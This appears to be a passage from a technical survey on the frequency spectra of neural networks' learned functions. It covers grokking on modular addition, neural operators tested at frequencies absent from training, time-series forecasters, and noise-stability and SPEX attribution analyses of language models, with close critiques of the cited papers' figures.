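The network receives no information about which labels we chose. Each number is a separate token with its own random starting weights, so nothing marks 5 as closer to 6 than to 90. Training doesn't favour one labelling of the answers either. Huang and Li (2025) note in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that, with suitable random starting weights, common optimisers such as Adam treat all answers alike, so renaming the answers in the training data renames the predictions in the same way. In the regression experiments, by contrast, the network received a position on a line or circle, so nearby positions were similar inputs.

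The target has no low-frequency preference under any of these labellings. Let it be 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. Then

target(a, b, c) = (1/113) Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k running from 0 to 112.

Frequencies k and 113 − k are the same wave, so each of the 56 frequencies holds 2/113 of the energy, or about 1.8%, and the constant term holds the remaining 0.9%. The low-frequency share at cutoff K is always (2K + 1)/113.

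The five key frequencies hold less than 9% of the target's energy, but the network is still accurate because accuracy only requires the right answer to have the highest score. Converting the scores to probabilities would hide the concentration of their energy in these frequencies, because a nearly perfect network's probabilities are almost identical to the target, whose energy is spread evenly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also found a strongly concentrated spectrum in the learned function of a network that had generalised.

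How concentrated the spectrum becomes depends on the network and the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counted how many of the 15 frequencies a network trained on addition modulo 31 needs to keep 95% of its accuracy. The average was 6.7 with ordinary backpropagation and Adam, and 9.3 with a different learning rule.

### How frequencies compete inside a unit

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied why a network ends up with particular frequencies. They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. Each unit's weights started as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended as a nearly pure wave at one of them.

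For small starting weights and units that square their input, they derive how each frequency grows within a unit. Let α be its height in the unit's input weights, β its height in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the phases of the two waves. Early in training,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D shrinks towards zero. The frequency that starts with large heights and a small mismatch wins. The value of k doesn't appear in the equations, so a low frequency has no advantage over a high one. This is very different from the regression networks, where learning time grew as k².

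A small head start is enough because growth speeds up with size. When D is zero and α and β are in balance, each height grows at a rate proportional to its square. If one frequency starts 11% higher than another, it is more than twice as high as the other by the time it has grown tenfold, and about 12 times as high by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

The frequencies that a network ends up using are therefore random, as experiments also show. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 from 15 random starts, and the units' dominant frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48.

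He et al. derived these equations for training on the complete table, where generalisation can't be delayed because no pairs are held out. When they held out a quarter of the pairs, the same competition took place during memorisation but left each unit with a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then pruned the losing frequencies, and the test loss dropped sharply.

Their network as a whole used all 11 frequencies, because different frequencies dominated different units. A concentrated spectrum is therefore common after grokking but not necessary for it. In a wide network, the concentration may exist only within individual units and could be absent from the spectrum of the outputs.

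*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that a theory of this kind splits the weights into Fourier components at the outset, and so assumes that these components are the relevant ones instead of explaining why training finds them.

### Spectral entropy collapse

A warning sign would be more useful if it didn't require knowing the frequencies at all. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose one based on the activations in the last layer before the scores. Despite its name, it doesn't involve a Fourier transform or the network's outputs. They ran 512 training examples through a one-layer transformer and calculated how strongly the activations varied in each of 128 perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). If p_i is the fraction of the total variance in direction i, the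 normalised spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 128.

It is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. A value of 0.79 corresponds to about 46 equally strong directions, and 0.61 to about 19.

They also measured Fourier alignment in five runs of addition modulo 97. For each of the ten strongest directions, they found the wave in a + b that correlated best with the activations along it, then averaged the ten correlations. The networks generalised after 14,260 steps on average (range 9,200 to 26,500).

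| Phase | Training steps | Spectral entropy | Fourier alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to about 200 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Rises from 0.115 to 0.25 |
| Entropy collapse | About 200 to generalisation | Falls from 0.79 to 0.61 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.62 |
| Generalisation | Afterwards | Falls slowly | Levels off |

In the second phase, the two measures moved in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.82. The rise in alignment during the first phase is weaker evidence of progress, because the measurement uses training examples, and a network that has memorised their answers already separates them by their sums. A direction that was a random function of the sum would have a correlation of about 0.28 with its best match among the 96 available waves.

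In a separate set of ten runs, a clear drop in entropy came before generalisation every time, by 1,020 steps on average. That is about 7% of the 14,360 steps that generalisation took on average.

Truong and colleagues also propose a critical threshold of 0.609 that the entropy must fall below before a network generalises. But this is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, and three of the five networks in the alignment runs generalised while their entropy was still above it.

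To test whether the drop in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues blended 10% of another example's activations into each example's activations during training, which kept the entropy high. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the overall size of the weights on its normal course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and 2 of 30 networks failed to generalise in the time allowed. Blending also corrupts the information that the final layer receives, which could slow learning by itself. They accept that they haven't ruled out such side effects.

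Their forecasting formula is

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

The reported average error of 4.1% is for forecasts made at the last step before generalisation, when a forecast of "now" would have been almost exactly right. Forecasts reportedly first came within 20% of the true time about 12,000 steps in advance. At an entropy of 0.79, typical early in training, the formula gives about 14,600 steps, so these early forecasts are little more than the average. The formula explains about half of the variance in the remaining time, and its 95% interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way.

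Entropy gave a false alarm for a fully connected network trained modulo 41. It fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but the network's test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Fourier alignment never rose above about 0.05, so it was the more reliable measure here, though it depends on knowing the right waves. Truong and colleagues suggest that such networks lack the transformer's bias towards Fourier features. That can't be true in general, since He and colleagues and Swaroop both found Fourier features in fully connected networks that generalised.

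Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured a similar entropy on a transformer's weights instead of its activations. This entropy fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy had reached 95%. Two measures of simplification can therefore drop at different times, one before test accuracy jumps and the other after. Forcing the weight matrices to be simpler from the start never sped up generalisation on average and often prevented it.

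### Shortening the delay

If the delay comes from a network's freedom to memorise, removing some of that freedom should shorten it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, rescaled the vectors passed between a transformer's layers to a fixed length and limited the size of the scores. The average time to generalise modulo 113 fell from about 54,000 passes to about 2,400, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. Making the network attend equally to every token also removed the delay, which makes sense because the order of the two numbers doesn't affect their sum. In both cases, successful networks still relied on a few frequencies, since keeping only the five strongest preserved nearly all their accuracy.

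The fixed length does not help on every task. Yildirim also trained networks to combine two reorderings of five objects, where the result depends on which is applied first. Ordinary transformers generalised in eight of ten runs, but those with the fixed length did not generalise in any of their ten.

Sine units suit modular addition even better, because their output repeats as the sums do. Huang and Li prove that two sine units are enough to add any fixed number of terms, while the number of ReLU units has to grow with the number of terms. In their experiments, sine networks needed fewer examples and remained almost perfect on sums much longer than those in training. The learned activation functions described earlier also match the network to the task and speed up modular addition. A penalty on sensitivity to noise also shortens grokking, as the section on language models explains.

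### Finding the right waves

Earlier work found that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 seem to use all frequencies, and concluded that their method was quite unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the difference came from how the numbers were labelled, which had led researchers to look for the wrong waves.

Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. The same is true modulo 7 for the numbers from 1 to 6. There, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If we relabel each number by its exponent, called its discrete logarithm, the multiplication table becomes an addition table.

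Nguyen applied a Fourier transform to the weights that represent each number in a trained transformer. With ordinary labels, the spectrum was almost flat. With the exponents as labels, the spectrum of the same weights had four clear peaks, and the proportion of hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency rose from 0% to 97%. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) found the same effect with another measure. It also checked the reverse case, in which using exponents as labels made the spectrum for addition less concentrated. A researcher who monitored only the ordinary spectrum of a multiplication network could therefore miss the change completely. Reordering five objects is even harder to monitor this way, because no relabelling turns it into addition.

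An increase in the periodicity of hidden units doesn't reliably show that a network is about to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra found that periodicity rose before generalisation, but it also rose in every network that memorised its training data and never generalised.

Swaroop's experiments suggest why. Networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong answered only 0.40% of held-out sums correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then replaced each hidden unit's weights with perfect waves that kept the unit's dominant frequency and phases, and average accuracy rose to 95.8%. The repair imposed the shape of the waves, but the phases came from the trained networks, and in the strongly periodic units they were related in the way that addition requires. The same repair recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had only just finished memorising.

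These networks are a small, well-understood example of hidden capability. Fourier analysis revealed most of the algorithm long before test accuracy rose, and sometimes when it never rose. Fourier analysis is therefore better evidence of what a network has partly learned than of when, or whether, its answers will improve. Researchers could find the algorithm because they already knew that the task was addition and which waves to look for. They rarely know this much about what a large model has learned, and a later section discusses what a spectrum can reveal about hidden capabilities in such models.

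## Models of physical signals: tests at frequencies absent from training

In modular addition, the numbering of the tokens determined which frequencies counted as low. Physical signals don't have this problem, because positions in space and moments in time have a natural order. Researchers can train a model on signals with frequencies up to a chosen limit and test it on higher ones, so frequency defines the distribution shift.

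Many models of physical signals are neural operators, networks that take one function as input and return another. The input might be the load at every point of a membrane, and the output how far the membrane sags there. An ordinary simulation solves the governing equation again for each new load, while a trained neural operator needs only one forward pass, which is much faster but not always accurate.

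### Two ways to map a function to a function

Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, compare the two main designs. The first, the Fourier neural operator (FNO), is built from layers that do the following:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the layer's input.
2. Keep a fixed number of the lowest frequencies, called the retained modes, and discard the rest.
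3. Multiply the retained modes by learned weights, with separate weights for each frequency.
4. Transform back, add a linear function of the layer's input at each point, and apply a nonlinear unit.

The linear function in step 4 lets higher frequencies bypass the cutoff, and the nonlinear units create new ones. An FNO that retains 16 modes can therefore output a wave of frequency 20.

The second design, DeepONet, has no frequency cutoff and combines two networks. The branch network takes the input function and outputs numbers b_1 to b_K. The trunk network takes a position x and outputs t_1(x) to t_K(x). The prediction at x is the sum of b_k·t_k(x) over k, so the trunk supplies a set of shapes and the branch supplies their weights.

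In this section, "frequency" mostly describes the signals that go in and come out. It is closer to image frequency than to function frequency.

### An exact split of the error

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, study Poisson's equation on a square whose opposite edges join up, a two-dimensional version of the loaded string in the regression section. A wave in the load with frequency k produces the same wave in the exact solution, divided by λ = 4π²k².

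Their model is neither an FNO nor a DeepONet. It multiplies each wave by h(λ), where h is a polynomial of degree 40 that training should bring close to 1/λ. If f_i is the height of wave i in the load, the squared error is exactly

Σ λ_i (1/λ_i − h(λ_i))² f_i².

The first λ_i appears because Dong and Cheng measure the error in the solution's slope. The bracket depends only on the model, and f_i² depends only on the input. Unlike the kernel formula for shifted inputs, this formula has no cross-terms, because the model never mixes waves.

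The model was trained on loads with frequencies up to 12 and tested on mixtures with frequencies up to 28. Across the test inputs, the error had a correlation of 0.940 with the size (square root of energy) of the input's tail, the part outside the training band. The correlation was only 0.314 with either of two in-band terms, which are the size of the input's in-band part multiplied by the model's largest or average mismatch there.

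Much of this follows from the set-up. Training doesn't constrain h above the training band, and under the formula any mismatch there causes an error proportional to the height of the wave. The two in-band terms also had to give the same correlation, because the mismatch is a single number for a given model and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. The value 0.314 is therefore the correlation between the error and the size of the in-band input.

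The error depends heavily on input size because the model is linear, so doubling the load doubles the error. When all the test frequencies had appeared in training, the error's correlation with input size alone was 0.980. The average frequency of the in-band input, which ignores size, had almost no correlation with the error in any of six test distributions. Dividing each error by the size of the correct solution would have made the test more demanding.

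The correlation can also be high when the new frequencies add little error. In a related experiment, the mean error was 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ on familiar inputs and 5.80 × 10⁻⁵ on inputs with a high-frequency tail, a rise of only 8%. Poisson's equation damps high-frequency waves, so leaving one out of the solution adds little error. By this measure, omitting a wave of frequency 28 adds 1/28 as much error as omitting one of frequency 1 with the same amplitude in the load.

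The model hadn't learned its training band well either. Its largest mismatch there was 0.158. If the square has sides of length 1, which fits the eigenvalues in the paper, a model that always output zero would score 1/(2π), or 0.159. So at some frequency within the band, the model's response was wrong by at least 99%. In another experiment, Dong and Cheng tested a model on loads with frequencies of 8 and above, near the top of the training band. Its mean error was 0.033, while a model that always output zero would have had a mean error of at most 0.0034.

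That experiment used a better predictor, which weights the mismatch at each frequency by the input's energy there. Its correlation with the error was 1.000, as follows from the exact formula when there is no tail. Dong and Cheng point out that computing this predictor doesn't require the correct solution for the test input. But it does require 1/λ, and anyone who knows 1/λ can solve this equation exactly without a network.

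The size of the tail is more useful in practice, because computing it requires only the input and the training band. But the tail is a property of the input, not of the learned function. The learned function here is linear whatever h is, like the chequerboard detector in the first section, so its function frequency is as low as possible whether it handles the new waves well or badly. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that the learned function's low-frequency share predicts OOD error.

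### Failures without a high-frequency tail

In an FNO, the nonlinear units mix frequencies, so the exact split no longer holds. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested FNOs on Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material. They kept the grid at 128 points per side and made four versions of the data by removing all frequencies above 8, 16, 32 or 64, then tested each model on all four.

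High-frequency errors grew when the test data contained frequencies that the training data lacked. But the models also put false energy at high frequencies when the test data had fewer frequencies than the training data. Those inputs have no frequencies outside the training band, so a check for such frequencies would not have flagged them.

Sakarvadia and colleagues divide the error at each frequency by the true energy there, which can make small errors at high frequencies look large. When they changed the grid as well, the total loss hardly varied between test resolutions for Darcy flow but varied about tenfold for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids.

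Adding the physical equation to the loss didn't solve the problem. A model restricted to the frequencies in its training data avoided false high frequencies, but it couldn't predict real ones. Training on several resolutions helped, even when most of the examples were coarse and took little compute to produce.

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that some assumption about the target is unavoidable. They construct simple linear operators that agree at every point of a coarse training grid but differ between the points. If the test grid is m times finer and the input functions always have absolute values between a and 1, then for any learning method there is a target on which the mean squared error is at least

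(a²/4)(1 − 1/m),

however many examples the method sees. For a = 1 and m = 4, this is about 0.19. A limit on how abruptly the true and predicted outputs can change makes a guarantee possible. This is the same ambiguity as the ripple that vanished on the tenths.

### More Fourier modes, but no better at new frequencies

Xie and Luo tested an FNO and a DeepONet on a string whose wave speed varies along its length. The networks predict the string's shape at a fixed later time from its initial shape, which is a sum of sine waves, and the wave speed at each point. One test set adds sine waves of higher frequency than any in training, and another changes how rapidly the wave speed varies along the string.

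These are the FNO's mean errors, each divided by the size of the correct solution, so always predicting zero would score 1:

| Retained modes | Familiar inputs | New frequencies | Changed wave speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.207 | 1.298 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.199 | 1.356 | 0.059 |
| 32 | 0.239 | 1.467 | 0.060 |

Xie and Luo describe both designs as accurate on familiar inputs, although an error of 0.2 is a fifth of the solution's size. DeepONet was less accurate than the FNO on these inputs, but its error rose less sharply at new frequencies. Xie and Luo suggest that DeepONet's lack of a frequency cutoff may help, but they don't test this directly. With changed wave speeds, the FNO's error was less than a third of its error on familiar inputs, so that test set must have been easier and the result is weak evidence of robustness.

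At new frequencies, the FNO did worse than predicting zero, and retaining more modes raised the error. The network with 32 modes could process the widest range of frequencies but had the highest error on all three test sets. Retaining a mode lets a network represent that frequency, but the network still has to learn the right weights for it from data. The FNO's errors also spread over many middle and high frequencies, so the failure wasn't only a loss of the highest frequencies.

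The claim that extra modes do harm is less certain. Xie and Luo used one random seed, and all three networks had six to seven times as much error at new frequencies as on familiar inputs. The network with 32 modes may just have fit worse overall. It is safer to conclude that quadrupling the number of modes didn't help.

Retaining more modes doesn't always make an FNO more accurate, even on inputs similar to its training data. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Fourier Neural Operators from a Spectral Perspective*, found that it didn't reduce the error on Darcy flow. In one of their fluid datasets, 1.2% of the Fourier coefficients held 99% of the energy, so learning the rest would barely have reduced the loss. They then trained a second FNO to predict the first one's errors, a third to predict the errors that remained, and so on. This reduced the error on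 Darcy flow from 0.0067 to 0.0036. The best versions retained more modes than an ordinary FNO, so the extra modes were useful once networks were trained on the remaining errors.

Qin and colleagues also found that FNOs are biased towards the frequencies that dominate the target, which aren't always the lowest. In a chemical reaction model with most of its energy at frequencies 5 to 10, the FNO's largest advantage over a convolutional network was in that range. Rahaman and colleagues' plain networks, by contrast, learned frequency 5 first even when it had the least energy. DeepONets seem closer to the plain networks. According to *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026), their branch network fits slowly varying components well and underfits fast ones, although giving the fast ones more weight in the loss can offset this.

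### Forecasting models

Time-series foundation models are networks trained on many kinds of series, such as sales and electricity use, to forecast new series without further training. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied how design choices affect which frequencies these models can forecast. They mostly compared Chronos with its successor, Chronos-Bolt.

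One choice is the patch size, the number of consecutive values the model combines into one unit before processing. Chronos-Bolt normally uses a patch size of 16. Given the series sin(8t) + sin(117t), it continued the slow wave but not the fast one. A version trained with a patch size of 1 forecast the fast wave much better, and Yu and colleagues found the same difference when they varied the two frequencies.

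They explain this by how the model represents patches: when the patch size is large, slow and fast patches have nearly perpendicular representations. Most training series have their main structure at low frequencies, so attention becomes aligned with the slow directions. Slow patches then get much larger attention scores and determine which parts of the series the model combines.

The outcome also depends on how the fast wave's frequency relates to the slow wave's. With the same patch size of 16, Chronos-Bolt forecast the fast wave much better when it was sin(128t) than when it was sin(117t). Because 128 is a multiple of 8, the fast wave looks the same in every cycle of the slow one, so attention that follows the slow cycle preserves it. A test at frequency 128 alone would have suggested that the model could handle fast waves in general.

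Two other choices affect how much fine detail survives:

- **How numbers enter the model.** Chronos sorts values into bins and learns a separate representation for each bin, which exaggerates small differences. It reproduced small-scale patterns that models with a continuous representation missed.
- **The training loss.** When a series jumped at random between 0 and 1, a model trained on squared error forecast values near the average, while Chronos, trained to predict the probability of each bin, chose 0 or 1.

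A preference for low frequencies can also help. When a slow wave was buried in random noise, the larger patch size gave the better forecast because the fast part of the signal was no use for prediction. Chronos-Bolt did well on standard benchmarks, but earlier work had found that the original Chronos forecast chaotic systems better. The two models differ in all three choices, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of patch size, but it shows that success on familiar kinds of series may not carry over to new ones.

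*FreIE* (Sun, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured errors by frequency for ten task-specific forecasters on readings from electricity transformers. The most accurate, FITS, had an error of 0.15 in the lowest tenth of frequencies, 0.72 in the middle range and 1.08 in the upper half. Sun and colleagues report that error rose with frequency for every model except TimesNet, whose error was lowest at high frequencies. But in their figures FreTS is also an exception, with a lower error in the middle range (0.23) than at low frequencies (0.80). High-frequency errors in real data are ambiguous because some of the fast variation is noise that no model could forecast.

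The input's spectrum can help predict how useful a foundation model will be. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) cites large evaluations in which these models beat simpler ones by more when a series had its energy concentrated at a few frequencies. This concentration is different from a low-frequency share, because a pure fast wave is as concentrated as a pure slow one. High concentration also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Chronos-Bolt failed to forecast sin(8t) + sin(117t), which has all its energy at two frequencies.

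## Language models: estimating the spectrum with noise and with masked words

Each token in a prompt is an input to a language model's learned function, so a prompt of a few hundred words gives it hundreds of inputs. Even if each token could take only two values, a function of 256 tokens would have 2^256 Fourier coefficients, a number with 78 digits. Researchers avoid computing them all in two ways. One is to add random noise to the input and measure how much the output changes, which gives an upper bound on the energy at high degrees. The other is to hide words in a single prompt and work out which combinations of words the output depends on.

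### Noise stability

Average sensitivity, from the first section, changes one input at a time and has no natural version for inputs that are real numbers. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose noise stability instead, which disturbs every input at once. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the noise applies to these numbers:

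1. Draw a list X of independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Draw a second list Z in the same way and compute Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, with ρ between 0 and 1. Y has the same distribution as X, and each number in it has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in X.
3. Run the model on both lists. The noise stability at ρ is the average of f(X)f(Y) over many such pairs.

For Gaussian inputs, a function splits into products of Hermite polynomials, which the section on kernels introduced. The simplest component is a single input, and the average of XY is ρ. The next is (X² − 1)/√2, and the average of its values at X and Y multiplied together is ρ². In general, a component of degree k keeps a fraction ρ^k of its energy, so

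stability at ρ = Σ ρ^k·W(k),

where W(k) is the energy at degree k. At ρ = 1 this is the total energy, and as ρ falls the high degrees disappear first.

Haris and colleagues calculate the stability of a single ReLU exactly, as a series in ρ that begins 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π). These coefficients are the energies at degrees 0, 1 and 2. The total energy over all degrees is 1/2, so 32% is at degree 0, 50% at degree 1 and 16% at degree 2, which leaves about 2% for all higher degrees. Nobody has such a formula for a whole language model. One could measure the stability at many values of ρ and solve for the energies, but ρ¹⁴ and ρ¹⁵ are so similar that small measurement errors would cause large errors in the energies. It is easier to bound the total energy above some degree.

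### A bound on the high-degree share

Suppose the stability is at least 1 − δ of the total energy, and let w(k) be the share of energy at degree k. The part lost to noise is then at most δ:

δ ≥ Σ (1 − ρ^k)·w(k) ≥ (1 − ρ^T) · (share at degree T or above).

The second step drops the degrees below T and replaces k with T in the rest, which can only make the sum smaller. So the share at degree T or above is at most

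δ/(1 − ρ^T).

With δ = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 and T = 15, this is 0.01/0.794, or about 0.013. (The version of this lemma in the paper's main text has the base of a logarithm upside down, which would make the bound hold at every degree. The appendix has it right.)

δ is easiest to estimate from the differences between paired outputs. It equals the average of (f(X) − f(Y))² divided by twice the average of f(X)². For yes/no inputs and outputs, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives a similar bound from noise sensitivity, the probability that randomly flipping inputs changes the output. In this case, δ is twice that probability.

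As ρ approaches 1, the bound approaches the mean degree divided by T, which is the average-sensitivity bound from the first section. A smaller ρ can give a tighter bound when a little of the energy is at a very high degree. For example, a function with 99% of its energy at degree 1 and 1% at degree 256 has a mean degree of 3.55, so the sensitivity bound allows up to 24% of the energy at degree 15 or above. The stability bound at ρ = 0.95 allows up to 11%. Both are far above the true figure of 1%.

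### Bounds for four language models

Haris and colleagues report both bounds for four language models with inputs of 256 tokens and a cutoff at degree 15:

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

These are upper limits on the high-degree share, and nobody has measured the actual energies. The stability bounds are tighter, but without the true values we can't tell whether they are "more accurate", as the paper says. The paper also calls the figures percentages, although its lemma gives a fraction. GPT-2's limit is 0.05% if they are fractions, and a hundred times lower if they are percentages. The values of ρ and δ behind the table would show which is right, but the paper doesn't give them.

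A bigger problem is that the total energy includes the constant term. The function 10 + x1x2...x15 has 99% of its energy in the constant and only 1% at degree 15, even though all of its variation is at degree 15.

Judging by the numbers in the table, something like this seems to be happening. Noise removes at least a fraction 1 − ρ of every component except the constant. If v is the share of energy that isn't constant, then δ is at least (1 − ρ)v, and it follows that the bound at degree 15 is at least v/15 for any ρ. A bound of 0.0005 for GPT-2 therefore requires v to be below 1%. Over 99% of the energy would then come from GPT-2's average output, and we would learn almost nothing from the bound about how the rest varies. The same reasoning limits v to at most 30% for BERT and RoBERTa and 24% for Gemma. If the researchers had subtracted the average output first, no model could have scored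 below 1/15, or 6.7%.

Degree is also unusual here because the inputs are the numbers in the embeddings, and each token has hundreds of them or more. A component of degree 15 could involve fifteen numbers from the same token, so the table doesn't establish a limit on how many tokens the model combines. And because the inputs are random Gaussian numbers, the bounds describe the model's behaviour on inputs that almost never correspond to any text.

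### A few influential tokens

Haris and colleagues also measured how strongly each token affects the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, using the average size of the output's slope with respect to the token's embedding. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence. Every token had some influence, but only 5 to 10 of the 256 had at least a tenth of the total.

They compare this with a theorem of Friedgut's, which says that a yes/no function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on only a limited number of inputs. For these models, they calculate a limit of 1,024 influential tokens and conclude that the theorem is too loose to explain what they saw. But no more than ten tokens can each have at least a tenth of the total influence, so a count of ten or fewer was guaranteed. The lower end of the count is informative because five tokens at that level account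 for at least half of the total influence, which is a strong concentration in a text of 256 tokens.

A function that depends on few tokens can have a higher degree than one that depends on many. The parity of five of 256 inputs has degree 5, while the average of all 256 has degree 1.

### Rewarding stability during training

Measuring a model's noise stability takes little enough compute to do during training, so one can also reward it. At each step, Haris and colleagues run the model on a training example and on a corrupted copy, in which each token stays the same with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise becomes a random token. They then lower the loss in proportion to the probability that an answer drawn from one output matches an answer drawn from the other.

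On addition modulo 113, this cut the time to generalise from about 4,500 steps to about 3,300, a 27% reduction. They call it a 36% acceleration because 4,500 is 36% more than 3,300. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on two or three of up to 100 inputs, they report a similar speed-up of about 35% when some labels are wrong.

They also tried predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. The model reached 70% validation accuracy in about 1,000 steps instead of 4,000, which they report as 75%, the reduction in steps. Their other headline figure, about 35% for modular addition, is in different units. As a reduction in steps, it is 27%. The text result is weak evidence about models of a useful size, because the model had only four layers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens, inputs of 20 tokens and 1,000 training examples, and the researchers tried many settings of the reward.

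The extra run also takes time. A normal training step takes roughly as much computation as three runs of the model, so one more run adds about a third to the computation for each step. That would cancel almost all of the saving on modular addition.

It is surprising that the reward helps on these tasks, because changing either number always changes a sum modulo 113, which makes the target about as unstable as a function can be. Haris and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but one possible explanation is that the reward also favours confidence. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers is perfectly stable, but its two answers agree less than 1% of the time.

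In a run on sparse parity without the reward, stability started high and fell towards the target's value, which is ρ^k for a parity of k inputs. It began to fall well before the validation loss dropped, so it gave an early sign of generalisation. The sign was easy to read because the target's stability was known beforehand, which is not the case for ordinary text.

### Treating words as switches

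The other approach takes one prompt and treats each word as a switch that is on when the word is present and off when a placeholder replaces it. The model's output for that prompt is then a function of yes/no inputs, with a Walsh–Hadamard expansion like those in the first section. The degree of each term is easy to interpret because it is the number of words whose switches are multiplied together in that term.

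The output has to be a single number. For a model that judges film reviews, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's raw score for "positive". For a model that writes answers, it uses the probability that the model gives its original answer when some of the input words are missing. The switches can also represent sentences or parts of an image.

The running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Whether "never" makes the review more positive or more negative depends on whether "fails" is also in the sentence. Methods that score each word separately can't express this, but a degree-2 term can.

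### How SPEX finds the large terms

A prompt of 1,000 words has over eight trillion groups of five words, so checking each one is hopeless. SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero:

1. Take eight master switches and tie each word to a random selection of them. The 2⁸ = 256 settings of the master switches give 256 versions of the prompt. Run the model on all of them and take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. Each of the resulting numbers is a sum of many of the original coefficients, but with luck at most one of these is large.
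2. To find out which one, choose a group of words, reverse their switches in all 256 versions, and repeat the transform. A coefficient changes sign if its term contains an odd number of the reversed words. After several such groups, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words in the term.
3. Choose the groups using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a damaged message. The small coefficients in each sum can corrupt some of the signs, and the code corrects a limited number of these errors.
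4. Subtract each coefficient found from every sum that contains it. This often leaves another sum with only one large coefficient, so repeat until nothing new turns up.

The whole procedure runs with three different random assignments of words to master switches. The number of model runs is about

C · 2^b · t · log₂ n,

where n is the number of words, C = 3 is the number of assignments, b = 8 is the number of master switches and t = 5 is the strength of the code. Kang and colleagues needed 31,488 runs for prompts of 93 to 215 words and 43,008 for prompts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. With four master switches the cost is 16 times lower, but the results are less accurate.

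The strength of the code also limits what SPEX can find. SPEX is guaranteed to identify a term only if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues chose t = 5 because most of the large terms have fewer than five words. With this limit, a five-word term is guaranteed to be identified only if every sign is right. Longer terms have no guarantee, so the search would tend to miss them.

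### What R² says about the spectrum

The terms that SPEX finds add up to an approximation of the model's output. Kang and colleagues score it on 10,000 new random masks per prompt with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the approximation)/(variance of the output).

This score has a direct connection to the low-frequency share. Suppose we approximate the output using only terms up to degree d. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the true and approximate coefficients. The best choice is to copy the true coefficients up to degree d exactly, and the error is then the energy above degree d. The variance is all the energy except the constant term, so for the best approximation

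R² = (energy at degrees 1 to d)/(energy at all degrees from 1 up).

This is the low-frequency share with the constant left out, which avoids the problem with the table of bounds. So anyone who publishes the R² of a degree-d approximation under uniformly random masks has also published an estimate of the spectrum. Kang and colleagues did this for several standard methods that they compared with SPEX:

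| Text | Degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | | |
| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Questions needing arithmetic, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |

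DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, received the reviews, and a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights received the questions. Cells are blank where listing every possible term would have taken too much computation.

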